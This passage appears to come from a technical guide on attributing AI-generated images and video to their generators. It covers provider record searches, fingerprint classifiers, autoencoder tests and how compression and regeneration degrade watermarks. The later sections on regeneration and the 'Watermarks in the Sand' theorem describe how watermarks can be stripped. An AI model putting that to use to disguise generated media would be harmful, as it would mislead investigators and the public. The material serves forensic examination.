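The test doesn't require the editing tool's weights, but someone has to be able to run the tool. For the reporter's clip, the tool is the background editor, not Sora, so Sora's closure alone would not prevent the test. Jiang and colleagues have tested only still images and suggest video as future work.

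### Searching the provider's records

A provider can search for a file among its own outputs, including those that nobody published. If its logs link each output to a session, a match can also reveal the account, the time, the prompt and any picture the user uploaded, which may be the missing parent. No public search can provide all of this. Finding no match is also more informative than in a public search if the provider kept a record of every output and the search can match files that have been edited.

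OpenAI's internal search tools for Sora used sound as well as images. The company calls them highly accurate but gives no error rates. The sound search could help with the reporter's clip, because the editor changed much of the picture by replacing the background but may have left the soundtrack alone. An examiner without access to OpenAI's tools can still compare the clip's soundtrack with that of any candidate parent found elsewhere.

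The storage needed depends on what the provider keeps. If it stores a 64-bit hash for one frame per second, a ten-second clip needs 80 bytes and a billion clips need 80 gigabytes. A learned description with 512 numbers per frame, at two bytes each, would be better at finding edited versions but would take about 10 terabytes. The clips themselves, at 5 megabytes each, would take 5 petabytes, but only they would let somebody check a match by eye.

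The privacy risk is harder to reduce. A complete archive has to include private drafts as well as published work, and the uploads may show people who never agreed to be included. Storing hashes instead of pictures helps only partly, because anyone with access to the hashes and the account records can look up who made a picture they already have. The examiner also has to show the provider the file, which may be confidential. These risks are one reason to delete such records, and a provider may do so when it closes a service, as OpenAI plans to do with Sora's data.

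The platform where somebody posted the file may also have useful records. In *Beyond Pixels*, Bharati and colleagues note that image hosts may keep metadata the public can't see, and that the hosts could use it in their own analysis or in response to a legal demand. The reporter's clip had no metadata when its maker posted it, but the platform may still have a record of which account uploaded it and when. It may also have an earlier upload of the same scene. Sora's closure would not affect those records.

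## Attributing an image or video to a generator from the traces it left

When a file has no readable mark and searches have found neither its parent nor a record of its making, the examiner can still look for model traces, the unintended regularities that much of the literature calls fingerprints. These traces can indicate which generator or family of generators made the file, but not which account was used or which parent the file came from.

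### Where the traces come from

One well-understood source is the way a decoder enlarges the latent, typically by doubling its width and height several times. A simple way to double a row of values is to put a zero after each one and let a learned filter fill the gaps:

10, 20, 30 → 10, 0, 20, 0, 30, 0 → 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, …

The filter applies different weights at the old positions and the new ones. If the weights don't quite balance, every second pixel comes out slightly too bright in every picture the model makes. The eye can't see this pattern, but it appears as a peak in the picture's frequency spectrum, which separates coarse shapes from fine, repeating detail. A decoder that enlarges a 64 × 64 grid to 512 × 512 in three doublings can leave patterns that repeat every two, four and eight pixels.

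A network's architecture, or design, limits which patterns can occur, and training determines how strong each one is. Two models with the same architecture but different training data therefore leave similar but not identical traces. Researchers first studied this in generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Yu and colleagues showed that images from different GANs carry distinct traces, and that Frank and colleagues found consistent patterns in the images' frequencies. Tianyun Yang and colleagues then found that the trace of a GAN's architecture persists even after the model is fine-tuned or retrained.

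A trace is much weaker than the picture around it. One way to measure it is to subtract a smoothed copy of each image from the original and average what is left over many images. If the leftover picture content varies by 3 brightness levels and the trace has a strength of 0.1 levels, averaging n images reduces the variation to 3/√n. It then takes 900 images to reduce the variation to the strength of the trace, and 8,100 to reduce it to a third of that. Forensic examiners identify individual cameras from their sensor noise in a similar way.

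A neural network can learn to recognise a trace without this averaging. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, trained one to tell 25 generators apart, and their tests showed that it relied mainly on fine texture. When they removed the lower half of the frequency range, which holds most of the visible content, the network identified the right generator for 46% of images. When they removed the upper half instead, accuracy fell to 14%, compared with 4% for guessing.

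They also combined the fine texture of a generated image with a real photograph or a plain grey field. As the texture became stronger, the network increasingly attributed the image to the generator the texture came from. This confirms that the texture drives the attribution, but it also means that a picture can contain the trace of a generator that didn't make it.

Livne and colleagues could not determine how much of a trace comes from a model's weights and how much from its settings, such as the number of denoising steps. A provider may change those settings without telling anyone, so an examiner should prefer reference images made at about the same time as the file.

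### Choosing from a fixed list of generators

The simplest methods need only archived outputs. Livne and colleagues' classifier works in four steps:

1. The examiner collects images from every candidate generator and labels them.
2. The program cuts each image into squares of 64 × 64 pixels, so a 1024 × 1024 image gives 256 squares.
3. A small neural network learns to give each square a score for every generator on the list.
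4. For a queried image, the program averages the scores over all the squares and names the generator with the highest average.

If s_k(i) is the score of generator k for square i, and w_i is a weight that stops overlapping squares at the edges from counting twice, the answer is the k with the highest value of

Σ_i w_i · s_k(i)

They trained it with 750 images per generator, used another 250 to tune the training, and tested it on 400. On DRAGON, a collection in which 25 generators received the same captions, it attributed 98.9% of images correctly, compared with 62.0% for the best of four earlier methods. On OpenFake, which holds images from 27 open and commercial generators with unknown settings, it attributed 95.0% correctly. The OpenFake result is the better guide for an examiner because the examiner's archive will be just as mixed.

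The classifier also works with far fewer training images. With 75 per generator, its accuracy on DRAGON fell by only 2.5 percentage points, and with 8 it was still about 64%. It named the right generator 92% of the time from a single square of a picture, which helps when only part of the picture survives.

In about 85% of its mistakes on both collections, the classifier confused two models from the same family, or Stable Diffusion 1 with Stable Diffusion 2. So when it names one fine-tuned version of a model, the family is more likely to be correct than the version.

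A fixed-list classifier assigns every image to a category on its list. This one had no category for real photographs, so it assigned those to generators too. Before relying on its result, an examiner needs other evidence that AI made the image and a reason to think the right generator is on the list.

### Allowing the answer "unknown"

An open-set method can label an image as unknown instead of attributing it to a known generator. Livne and colleagues converted the averaged scores into probabilities and rejected an image as unknown if the highest probability fell below a threshold. To test this, they trained the classifier on 17 of the 27 OpenFake generators, treated the other ten as unknown, and repeated the experiment with five random splits. They set the threshold to accept 95% of images from the known generators.

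The results varied enormously between the generators they had left out:

| Generator left out of training | Its images correctly rejected |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| SDXL | 41% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

High confidence doesn't show that the true generator was on the classifier's list. Some of the failures are understandable, since the classifier often mistook a fine-tuned model for a related one on the list, and Midjourney 7 was still listed when Midjourney 6 was left out. But the classifier also assigned images from DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 to listed generators with high confidence, though the list contained no obvious relative of either. Examiners can measure the problem in their own archive by leaving out one generator at a time and counting how many of its images the classifier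 accepts as coming from another.

If outputs from a missing generator turn up later, the whole network doesn't need to be retrained. Livne and colleagues refitted only the last layer of the 17-generator network to cover all 27 generators, which took about two minutes. Accuracy was 85.1% on the ten new generators and fell from 95.8% to 93.3% on the original 17.

### Matching against a few reference images

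Sometimes only a handful of verified outputs survive. Wang, Cheng and colleagues designed a method called LIDA for this case. It treats attribution as a search for the most similar reference image:

1. The program keeps only the three lowest bits of each colour value, which hold the faintest detail. It sets the value to 0 if all three bits are 0, and to 255 otherwise. The value 168 is 10101000 in binary and becomes 0, while 173 is 10101101 and becomes 255.
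2. A neural network learns general features of these high-contrast noise pictures by sorting real photographs into everyday categories.
3. The developers adjust the network with a few reference images per generator and an equal number of real ones. This step groups images from the same generator and separates AI images from real ones.
4. For a query, the program finds the reference image with the most similar features and gives the query the same label.

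The main test covered eight generators plus real photographs, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The table compares LIDA with Livne and colleagues' network, which they had trained on another collection and adapted by refitting the last layer.

| Reference images per generator | LIDA | Livne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 48–52% |
| 5 | 54.1% | Not reported |
| 10 | 54.0% | 72% |

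LIDA's accuracy varied widely between generators. With ten references, it recognised 98.5% of the images from BigGAN, the only GAN in the test, but just 23.6% of those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 13.1% of those from Wukong, another diffusion model. When Wang and colleagues merged the similar diffusion models into one group, leaving four categories, average accuracy rose to 88.7%.

LIDA did worse when it had to choose among more generators. In Livne and colleagues' tests, it named the right generator for only 24.0% of the DRAGON images, even with the whole training set as references. LIDA's tests with JPEG compression stopped at quality 85, which is milder compression than many files receive.

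One practical advantage of the method is that it shows the examiner which reference image produced the answer, so someone can check whether that image really came from the named generator. But at these accuracies, a match is a lead to follow up with a stronger test.

### Recovering a family tree from images alone

An examiner may have no outputs at all from the right generator but plenty from its relatives. Livne and colleagues found that their classifier could group related models, although nobody had told it which ones were related. They built a family tree in three steps:

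1. For each test image, they recorded 1,024 numbers from the layer just before the network's final scores.
2. They averaged these numbers over all the test images from a generator and reduced the average to its 64 most informative components.
3. A clustering program joined the two most similar generators, then the next most similar pair or group, until it had connected all 27.

Models that share weights or a decoder leave similar textures, so they end up close together in the tree. Seven of the eight models in the Flux family formed one branch. It included HiDream, which reuses the Flux autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained as a pair), but not Flux 1.1 Pro. The five SDXL models formed another tight group, while Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a new architecture and autoencoder, was separate from the older Stable Diffusion models. To check the tree, Livne and colleagues rebuilt it 1,000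 times from resampled images, and 21 of its 26 internal branches appeared in at least 95% of the rebuilt trees.

An examiner could therefore use a closed service's outputs to identify the public model it was built on, even if the company never disclosed it. The examiner might then be able to use that model's autoencoder for further tests.

The tree compares averages over hundreds of images, though, so it does not show how reliably a single file can be placed. It is more useful for a batch of files that probably share a source, such as everything one account posted in a week. Livne and colleagues also clustered individual images from the ten generators they had left out of training. The program found between five and nine groups, depending on the split, and most groups came almost entirely from one generator. When it made a mistake, it usually put images from related generators in the same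 group.

### Testing with the generator's autoencoder

If the generator's autoencoder survives, an examiner can test whether an image fits it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AEDR*, do this by passing the image through the autoencoder twice:

1. The program encodes and decodes the image x, which gives a copy x′, and measures the average squared difference between the two.
2. It encodes and decodes x′, which gives x″, and measures the difference again.
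3. It divides the first difference by the second.
4. It multiplies the ratio by a measure of how uniform the picture is, because plain and busy pictures otherwise give different ratios, and compares the result with a threshold.

Without the correction in step 4, the score is

t = difference(x, x′) / difference(x′, x″)

An image from this generator has already come out of the same decoder, so both passes change it by about the same amount and t is close to 1. Any other image changes more on the first pass, which pulls it towards the kind of picture that the decoder produces. If the two differences are 0.0010 and 0.0009, t is about 1.1. If they are 0.0040 and 0.0010, t is 4. (These numbers are invented.)

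In tests on pairs drawn from eight generators, AEDR averaged 95.1% accuracy, compared with 70.4% for LatentTracer, an earlier method that was about 100 times slower. AEDR separated the generators' images from real photographs with 96.9% accuracy. It was least accurate for Kandinsky 2.1, at 82.9%, and wrongly attributed 43% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images to that model. Kandinsky's autoencoder rounds each part of the latent to the nearest entry in a fixed list, and the rounding error obscures the difference between the two passes through the autoencoder.

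A good classifier is at least as accurate as the test that uses the autoencoder. Livne and colleagues rebuilt the same benchmark, and their classifier scored 99.5% from the images alone. But a classifier needs training images from every candidate generator, while an examiner can set AEDR's threshold using only images from the suspected one. Wang, Yang and colleagues used 500 images, which could come from an archive.

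### When a public autoencoder replaces a lost one

About ten of the 25 generators in DRAGON use the SDXL autoencoder, so it could remain available after any one of them is gone. If a closed service used a public autoencoder unchanged, an examiner can run the same test as before. If the provider modified the decoder, the public version is only an approximation, and the examiner should first measure its accuracy on archived outputs.

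The disadvantage is that AEDR's score depends only on the image and the autoencoder. An image therefore gets the same score for any two generators that share an autoencoder, and a positive result applies equally to both. Three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, have byte-for-byte identical autoencoders.

To separate such siblings, an examiner needs the denoising networks as well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DNA*, first use AEDR to find the family, and accept an answer only if exactly one family passes. They then compare the models in that family:

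1. The program encodes the image into a latent z₀, and a captioning model describes the picture.
2. It adds known random noise ε to the latent at several strengths, which gives the noisy latent z_t.
3. Each candidate model estimates the noise from the noisy latent and the caption.
4. The program corrects for models that make larger errors on all images, and names the one with the smallest remaining error.

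For a diffusion model j, whose estimate of the noise is ε̂_j, the error is

e_j = ‖ε − ε̂_j(z_t, t, caption)‖²

A model should be slightly better than a sibling model at removing noise from its own pictures. All the candidate models receive the same noise and caption, so a lucky noise draw or a poor caption doesn't favour one of them.

The test covered 24 models in six families, with 100 images per model for calibration. DNA identified the right family for 92.25% of images and the exact model for 89.11%. Given the family in advance, it identified the exact model for 96.36%. It could also distinguish Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 to 1.5, even though they share an autoencoder and ran with the same settings.

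DNA also rejected 93.70% of images from sources outside the six families. But its second stage has no "unknown" option, so if an image from an unlisted sibling passes the family test, it will be attributed to one of the listed siblings. In a family with many private fine-tuned versions, the 89% figure therefore overstates how certain an exact name is. The method also needs every candidate's weights, so it suits open models whose developer has disappeared, or models whose provider kept the weights and is willing to run the test.

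### Images made from a list of tokens

Some image generators, called autoregressive models, choose tokens one after another, as language models do. Each token stands for a vector from a fixed list, called a codebook, and a decoder turns the chosen vectors into pixels. AEDR does badly on many of these models, but the codebook provides a better test.

Zhao, Kerner and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation*, train a network to run the decoder backwards. It estimates the grid of vectors f behind a queried image, and the program then replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry and measures how far it had to move them:

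distance = ‖f − nearest(f)‖

If the model made the image, the original vectors were all codebook entries, so the distance should be small. Vectors from a photograph or another model's image usually fall between the entries. For some models, Zhao and colleagues combine this distance with a ratio like AEDR's or use the ratio alone.

The test covered five autoregressive models and one diffusion model that also uses a codebook. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified more than 99% of each model's images in nearly every comparison. The exception was Infinity, at 85.6% when the unmatched images came from LAION, a collection of web images. In a comparison with ordinary photographs, AEDR identified only 29.5% of the images from RAR, one of the models tested.

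Most of the gain comes from the backwards decoder. With RAR's own encoder in its place, the test recognised 6.2% of the images instead of 100%. Zhao and colleagues trained the backwards decoder on each model's output, using the vectors behind every picture. An archive of finished pictures doesn't contain those vectors, so the decoder is much easier to train while the generator is still running.

### What compression and resizing do to the scores

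Accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to accuracy on files that have passed through social media. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how common edits affect AEDR's scores and compared AEDR with their own replacement, SpCon.

The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random image from the target generator scores as a better match than a random image from another source. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The SpCon figures are for its strongest version, which also has reference images from the competing sources.

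| Change to the image | AEDR | SpCon |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.99 | Nearly 1.00 |
| JPEG compression at quality 90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Shrinking to 7/8 of the width and height | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Shrinking to 5/8 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Cropping to 7/8 and enlarging again | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Cropping to 5/8 and enlarging again | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Flipping | 0.60 | 0.95 |

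Slightly shrinking an image harmed AEDR far more than heavily compressing it did. A likely reason is that the decoder's patterns follow the pixel grid, and resizing moves them off it. Changes in brightness or colour, which don't alter the grid, had little effect.

SpCon uses the same two passes as AEDR but compares them separately in 16 frequency bands for each of the three colours, which gives 48 numbers instead of one. For each band, it computes

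z = log(energy of the first change) − log(energy of the second change)

Suppose the first pass changes an image by 8 units of energy in a low band and 2 in a high band, and the second pass by 4 and 2. The ratios for the two bands are 2 and 1, and the overall ratio is 10/6, or about 1.7. If compression removes nine tenths of the energy in the high band from both passes, the overall ratio rises to 8.2/4.2, or about 2.0, but the ratios for the two bands stay at 2 and 1. Real compression doesn't affect both passes so evenly. SpCon therefore also learns how the numbers shift, using 100 reference images per source, each in a clean version and six edited ones.

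SpCon's average AUROC was 0.97 on images sent through Telegram, WeChat and Facebook, compared with about 0.90 for AEDR. The Facebook images came from the site's tool for exporting account data, and a copy saved from someone's feed may have been processed differently.

Several edits in a row do much more damage than one. If someone crops a clip and a platform then shrinks and compresses it, the clip has been edited three times. SpCon's AUROC fell from 0.98 after one edit to 0.86 after two and 0.64 after three.

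The other methods also benefit from training on degraded images. Livne and colleagues trained a second classifier with blurred, compressed and resized copies. It was slightly less accurate than the original classifier on clean images (98.0% against 98.9%), but much more accurate when the upper half of the frequency range was removed (83% against 14%). Once Zhao and colleagues had included such changes in training, their test recognised 96% of RAR's images after JPEG compression at quality 60 and 98% after shrinking to half size. But in all of these experiments, each image received only one kind of damage.

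AUROC also leaves out the choice of threshold. If compression raises the typical AEDR score of a generator's images from 1.1 to 2, a threshold of 1.5 set on clean images will reject most of them, even if they still score lower than everything else. An examiner should therefore put the reference images through the same platform or edits as the file before setting a threshold. Regeneration by an outside tool is a different problem because the new decoder leaves its own trace.

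### Attributing video

All the methods above were developed and tested on still images, so their accuracy figures don't apply to video. An examiner can run a classifier on single frames, but it needs training on frames from the candidate video generators, because a company's image and video models may have quite different decoders.

Many video generators compress several frames into one latent and decode them together, so their traces can lie partly in how pixels change between frames, which a test of single frames can't detect. Video compression also discards the fine texture that these classifiers rely on most, so the frames that the file stores nearly whole are probably the best ones to test.

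Two mistakes can make a video classifier look better than it is. The first is putting frames from the same clip in both the training set and the test set. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames, but they show nearly the same scene and have been through the same compression, so the classifier can succeed by recognising the clip. All the frames of a clip need to stay in the same set. The second mistake is overlooking how each service exports video. Services use their own resolution, frame rate and compression settings, so the classifier may learn to recognise the export software instead of the generator. An examiner can reduce this risk by converting every reference clip to the same format and checking whether the accuracy holds.

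In the reporter's case, archived Sora clips and clips made with the background editor could serve as references for the two tools. If the editor replaced only the background and left the other pixels unchanged, squares from the person in front might match Sora and squares from the background might match the editor. If the editor decoded every frame again, its trace may dominate the whole picture, and a confident match with it would not be evidence against Sora as the original source.

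### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what is still available:

| Situation | Method | Most specific answer to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The provider kept the weights and will help, or the weights are public | Autoencoder test for the family, then comparison of noise estimates | The exact model, if it is among the candidates |
| The generator is autoregressive and its decoder and codebook survive | Distance from the codebook | The generator, or a group that shares those parts |
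| The weights are gone or withheld, but the autoencoder is public | Autoencoder test, with a threshold set on archived outputs | The family that shares the autoencoder |
| Only archived outputs survive, at least 75 or so per candidate | Classifier that can answer "unknown" | The generator, or its family if it has close relatives |
| Fewer than about ten verified outputs survive | Refitted classifier or search among reference images | A lead |
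| No outputs from the right generator survive, but there are several files from the same source | Clustering with known generators | The family |
| The provider is unknown | Classifier with a long list, then an autoencoder test for the family it suggests | The family, sometimes the generator |

Running two methods is useful where possible, because a disagreement may reveal a missing candidate or a badly set threshold. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier and an autoencoder test can both be responding to the same decoder.

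## What survives regeneration by an outside tool

Most watermarks and model traces are in fine detail that viewers don't notice. Compression and resizing degrade that detail, but regenerating the picture with an outside tool replaces it. People usually regenerate pictures for innocent reasons, such as changing a background or enlarging a small copy, so an examiner should expect regeneration even in files that nobody tried to disguise.

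### Why regeneration differs from compression

JPEG compression introduces fairly small errors that are the same every time at a given quality setting, so developers can train a watermark to survive them. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) contrasts JPEG compression with diffusion editing, which adds a lot of random noise and then uses a powerful model to rebuild the picture.

The model rebuilds what pictures normally contain. It can turn the noisy latent of a wooden boat into a picture of a boat with convincing planks, though perhaps not the original ones. A faint pattern encoding a 64-bit number is not part of what boats look like, so nothing in the model's training leads it to restore that pattern. *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (2025) notes that an edit can discard such signals unintentionally.

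According to *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026), the robust watermarks StegaStamp, TrustMark and VINE became much harder to decode after diffusion editing. Adobe's system uses TrustMark to look up a lost manifest, so regeneration can cut a file off from its signed record even if the repository is still running.

### When the answer names the last tool

Suppose generator A, since shut down, made a picture, and outside tool B regenerated it. B's decoder produced every pixel of the new file, so AEDR, which passes an image through an autoencoder twice, should give a score close to 1 for B's autoencoder and a higher score for A's. The examiner would then correctly identify B as the last tool used but would not learn that A made the original picture.

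A classifier that relies mainly on fine texture, like Livne and colleagues', should make the same mistake. Nobody seems to have measured how often attribution methods identify the last tool as the source of regenerated content.

When a test confidently identifies B, A may have generated the scene, B may have generated it, or B may have redrawn a real photograph. If A and B share an autoencoder, the family test gives the right answer for both, but the examiner can't tell whether the picture went through that decoder once or twice. As in the reporter's case, A's traces may survive in any region that B left unchanged.

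When company B's tool regenerates content made by company A's generator, separate detectors for the two companies' watermarks can both give a positive result, while a classifier that must choose one name from a list can identify only one company. Detecting both works best if the companies use different watermarking methods, since a second watermark made by the same method tends to overwrite the first.

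### How much noise a small pixel mark can bear

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved a limit on how well any detector can read a small pixel mark after regeneration. (This is a different group from the one that developed the codebook test.) The limit applies to watermarks that make a slightly altered copy of an existing picture, and it depends on four quantities:

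- Δ is the size of the change that the mark makes, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.
- L is the factor by which the encoder shrinks or stretches that change when it turns the picture into a latent.
- σ is the strength of the added noise relative to the latent, which is b_t / a_t in the formula for diffusion models.
- α is the detector's false positive rate.

With Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the limit is

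true positive rate ≤ Φ(L · Δ / σ − Φ⁻¹(1 − α))

The proof compares a marked picture with its unmarked version. The encoder turns them into two latents at most L · Δ apart, and the noise spreads each latent into a cloud of width σ. If the clouds overlap heavily, nobody can tell which latent a noisy one came from. Every later step, including the denoising, the decoding and the detector's test with its secret key, starts from that noisy latent, so it can't restore a difference that the noise has hidden.

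Suppose a mark shifts each of the 16,384 values in a latent by 0.01, while the values vary by about 1. The total shift is 0.01 × √16,384 = 1.28. The table shows the highest detection rates that the bound allows at three invented noise levels.

| Regeneration | σ | L · Δ / σ | Limit at a 1% false positive rate | Limit at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.2 | 6.4 | Nearly 100% | 95% |
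| Moderate | 0.6 | 2.1 | 42% | 0.4% |
| Heavy | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.001% |

The choice of false positive rate matters a lot in the middle row. After moderate regeneration, a mark might still provide a lead at a 1% false positive rate, but it would rarely provide strong enough evidence for an accusation.

These limits apply to a perfect detector that knows exactly what the unmarked picture looked like, and real detectors do worse. Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated images, at a false positive rate of 1%. For three of the watermarks, the detectors missed more than 99% of the images after regeneration. The fourth, StegaStamp, became unreadable only after a diffusion model had added substantial noise.

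StegaStamp's advantage comes from its larger, more visible mark. Its marked photographs had a PSNR of 28.5 dB, against 39 to 42 dB for the other three, so Δ was much larger. A provider can make a pixel mark better able to survive regeneration by distorting the picture more, but few want visibly worse pictures.

The bound does not strictly cover tools that encode and decode a picture without adding a fixed amount of noise, but in the experiments such tools also defeated the three weaker marks. A second theorem, on picture quality, shows that a model that can restore a noisy copy of the unmarked picture can restore the marked one almost as well. A file can therefore look undamaged after regeneration, and an examiner should not take good quality as a sign that the original pixels are intact.

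SynthID also marks finished pixels, so the bound applies to it in principle. But the bound's effect depends on the size of SynthID's mark and on the tool that regenerated the file, and the experiments tested four other watermarks. Google measured high detection rates for SynthID after ordinary edits, but those rates don't show whether its mark survives regeneration.

### Marks in the starting noise

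The bound is weak for marks in the starting noise, because changing that noise changes pixels throughout the picture and makes Δ very large. Zhao and colleagues tested Tree-Ring, an early scheme of this type, against three kinds of regeneration. The detector still found the mark in 99.4 to 100% of the images at a 1% false positive rate.

A mark placed in the initial noise influences the whole picture as it forms. If regeneration preserves the layout and main shapes, inversion can still recover a rough estimate of that noise, which is enough for a scheme such as Gaussian Shading.

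Besides the ordinary edits described above, Wang and colleagues tested PRC and Gaussian Shading++ against two kinds of light regeneration. One added a little noise to the image and removed it with a diffusion model, and the other compressed the image with a neural network. The false positive rate was at most one in a million, and the ranges cover two sets of prompts.

| Scheme | After light diffusion regeneration | After neural compression |
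|---|---|---|
| PRC | 88–91% | 86–89% |
| Gaussian Shading++ | 95–98% | 94–95% |

Light regeneration harmed PRC about as much as the blur did in the same tests. PRC did far better than the weaker pixel marks, even at a much stricter false positive rate. But neither test changed what the picture showed, so the figures don't cover background replacement, which changes the layout as well as the texture.

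These marks may also help with the last-tool problem. In the tests with related models described earlier, a detector usually found Stable Diffusion 2.1's mark in images that version 1.5 had generated, so a mark can identify the first model even when a second model has drawn every pixel. But those images showed new scenes, and the mark's persistence also makes forgery possible, so the mark alone does not prove that the first model produced what the picture shows.

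After a generator shuts down, a pixel-mark detector is easier to preserve than the model needed for inversion, but regeneration is more likely to remove the pixel mark.

### One picture at three strengths

In this example, an AI-generated picture shows a harbour at dusk, a red fishing boat with a name painted on its bow, and a man mending nets on the quay. To compare the evidence, we assume that the provider used every method: a signed manifest, a faint pixel mark and a mark in the starting noise. An outside tool then regenerates the whole picture without adding a mark of its own.

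After light regeneration, the picture looks the same at normal size. The name on the bow is still legible and the man has the same face, but the grain of the wood and the ripples on the water are new. The faint pixel mark is probably gone, although the bound doesn't rule out an ideal detector finding it. The mark in the starting noise is probably still readable, and a search should easily find the original if it is in the pool.

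After moderate regeneration, the boat and the quay are in the same places, but the letters on the bow spell something else and the man looks like a different person. A search trained on AI edits, like the one described earlier, may still find the original. A search by face would fail, and the name on the bow would mislead an examiner who relied on it.

Heavy regeneration preserves only the broad content of an image, such as a harbour with a boat on the left. Thousands of other pictures could match that content equally well, so resemblance no longer identifies the original.

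| Evidence | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool |
| Faint pixel mark, including a hidden trait | Usually lost | Lost | Lost |
| Stronger, more visible pixel mark | Often readable | Doubtful | Lost |
| Mark in the starting noise | Usually readable | Uncertain | Probably lost |
| First generator's traces | Mostly replaced | Replaced | Replaced |
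| Outside tool's traces | Present | Present | Present |
| Match with the parent in a search | Strong | Possible | Weak |

Only some of these entries rest on measurements. The others, especially in the moderate column, follow from how regeneration works.

The table suggests that an examiner who suspects regeneration should look for an earlier copy before spending much time on the file's pixels, because what the picture shows usually outlasts the marks and traces. If the search finds a copy that never went through the outside tool, the examiner can test it for marks and traces of A. The link between that copy and the file is still the weak point, but the examiner can check it by repeating the suspected edit on the copy if the tool is still available.

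### Can any watermark be impossible to remove?

The bound on pixel marks doesn't cover every design, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no watermark can be strong if two assumptions hold. A strong watermark is one that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without clearly lowering the quality of the output. The theorem covers text and images, including images with marks in the starting noise, and it holds even if the detector has a secret key and knows the prompt.

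The assumptions concern what the person altering the output can do:

1. They can judge whether an altered version is still as good a response to the prompt as the marked one.
2. They can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often. A long series of such changes can reach any other good response, and its end point eventually becomes independent of where it started.

Mathematicians call such a series a random walk, and say it has mixed once its position no longer depends on where it started. In the proof, every good response to a prompt is a place on a map, and a path connects two places if one small change turns one response into the other. The walk moves at random along these paths, except that any step that lowers the quality is rejected. Once the walk has mixed, its position depends only on the map. The map doesn't depend on the secret key, so the detector flags the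 final response as watermarked only at its false positive rate, α, as it would any unmarked response.

A good unmarked response must exist because a detector with a low false positive rate has to classify most good responses as unmarked. Otherwise, it would flag the work of many people who never used the generator.

In the simpler version of the theorem, the second assumption has to hold only for responses of at least roughly median quality. The guarantee therefore covers about half of the marked outputs:

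chance of removal ≈ (1 − α) / 2

number of attempted changes ≤ constant × (steps needed to mix) / (chance that a change preserves quality)

With a false positive rate α of 10%, the chance of removal is about 45%. A fuller version of the theorem extends the assumption to lower-quality responses, which raises that chance close to 1 − α.

The theorem requires equal quality but allows the content to change completely. If the prompt asked for an essay, the walk may end at a different essay that would get the same grade. This limits the theorem's use to an examiner, because once a walk has mixed, its output no longer depends on the starting picture. If the file still shows the reporter's scene, the walk has not mixed. Zhao and colleagues' bound does apply to recognisable descendants, but only to those with small pixel marks. Neither result rules out a mark in the starting noise that survives for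 as long as the picture is recognisable.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test on images, partially regenerating each one many times in a row. The average p-value rose from about 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature, and from about 0.00002 to 0.21 for Stable Diffusion's default watermark. GPT-4 rated the altered images only slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the model that altered the images was not much weaker than the ones that had generated them.

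### Do the assumptions hold?

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking a response is no harder than producing one. A model that can write a good essay should be able to recognise one, and they expect this to become easier as models improve. They defend the second by arguing that a watermark needs the same freedom to vary the response. If a prompt has only one correct answer, nobody can vary it to add a mark or to remove one.

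In the main reply, *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on text. To test mixing, they took two responses to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which of the two the altered text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model would have been right half the time. The first model was right in 98.84% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the remaining 53.

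The quality judgements were also unreliable. The best automatic judge scored 77.4%, on a scale where 100% means perfect agreement with human readers. In full trials, the walks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time, or 10.5% when counting only the cases where people confirmed that the text's quality had survived.

These results are consistent with the theorem, but they show that the tools of early 2025 did not meet its assumptions for text. Better models should make better judges, so the removal rates may be out of date. These rates also don't apply to images, where one regeneration can change every pixel.

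Harel-Canada and colleagues found that the walks erased some of the watermarks, but the altered text could still be traced to its parent every time. Although the test was easy, with only two candidates, it supports searching for the parent when a detector finds no watermark.

### A ceiling for tests that use only the pixels

Passive inference has a limit of its own. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, asks how well any test could work if it sees only the pixels and somebody may have edited the image first. The source is where an image really came from, and the target is the origin that the test has to confirm. A test f gives every image a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means full acceptance as coming from the target. Its robust gap is

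gap(f) = average score of target images − highest average score that edited source images can reach

The theorem uses the total-variation distance, which measures how much two distributions differ:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all possible images x

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no image in common. Yao proves that the best possible gap equals the smallest distance between the target images and any distribution that editing can produce from the source:

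largest gap over all tests f = smallest TV(target, Q) over all edited source distributions Q

If the edited distribution is fixed, the best test accepts every image that is at least as common in the target as in the edited source, and its gap equals the distance between the target and edited distributions. An editor would choose the edits that minimize this distance. By the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, it makes no difference whether the test or the edits are chosen first.

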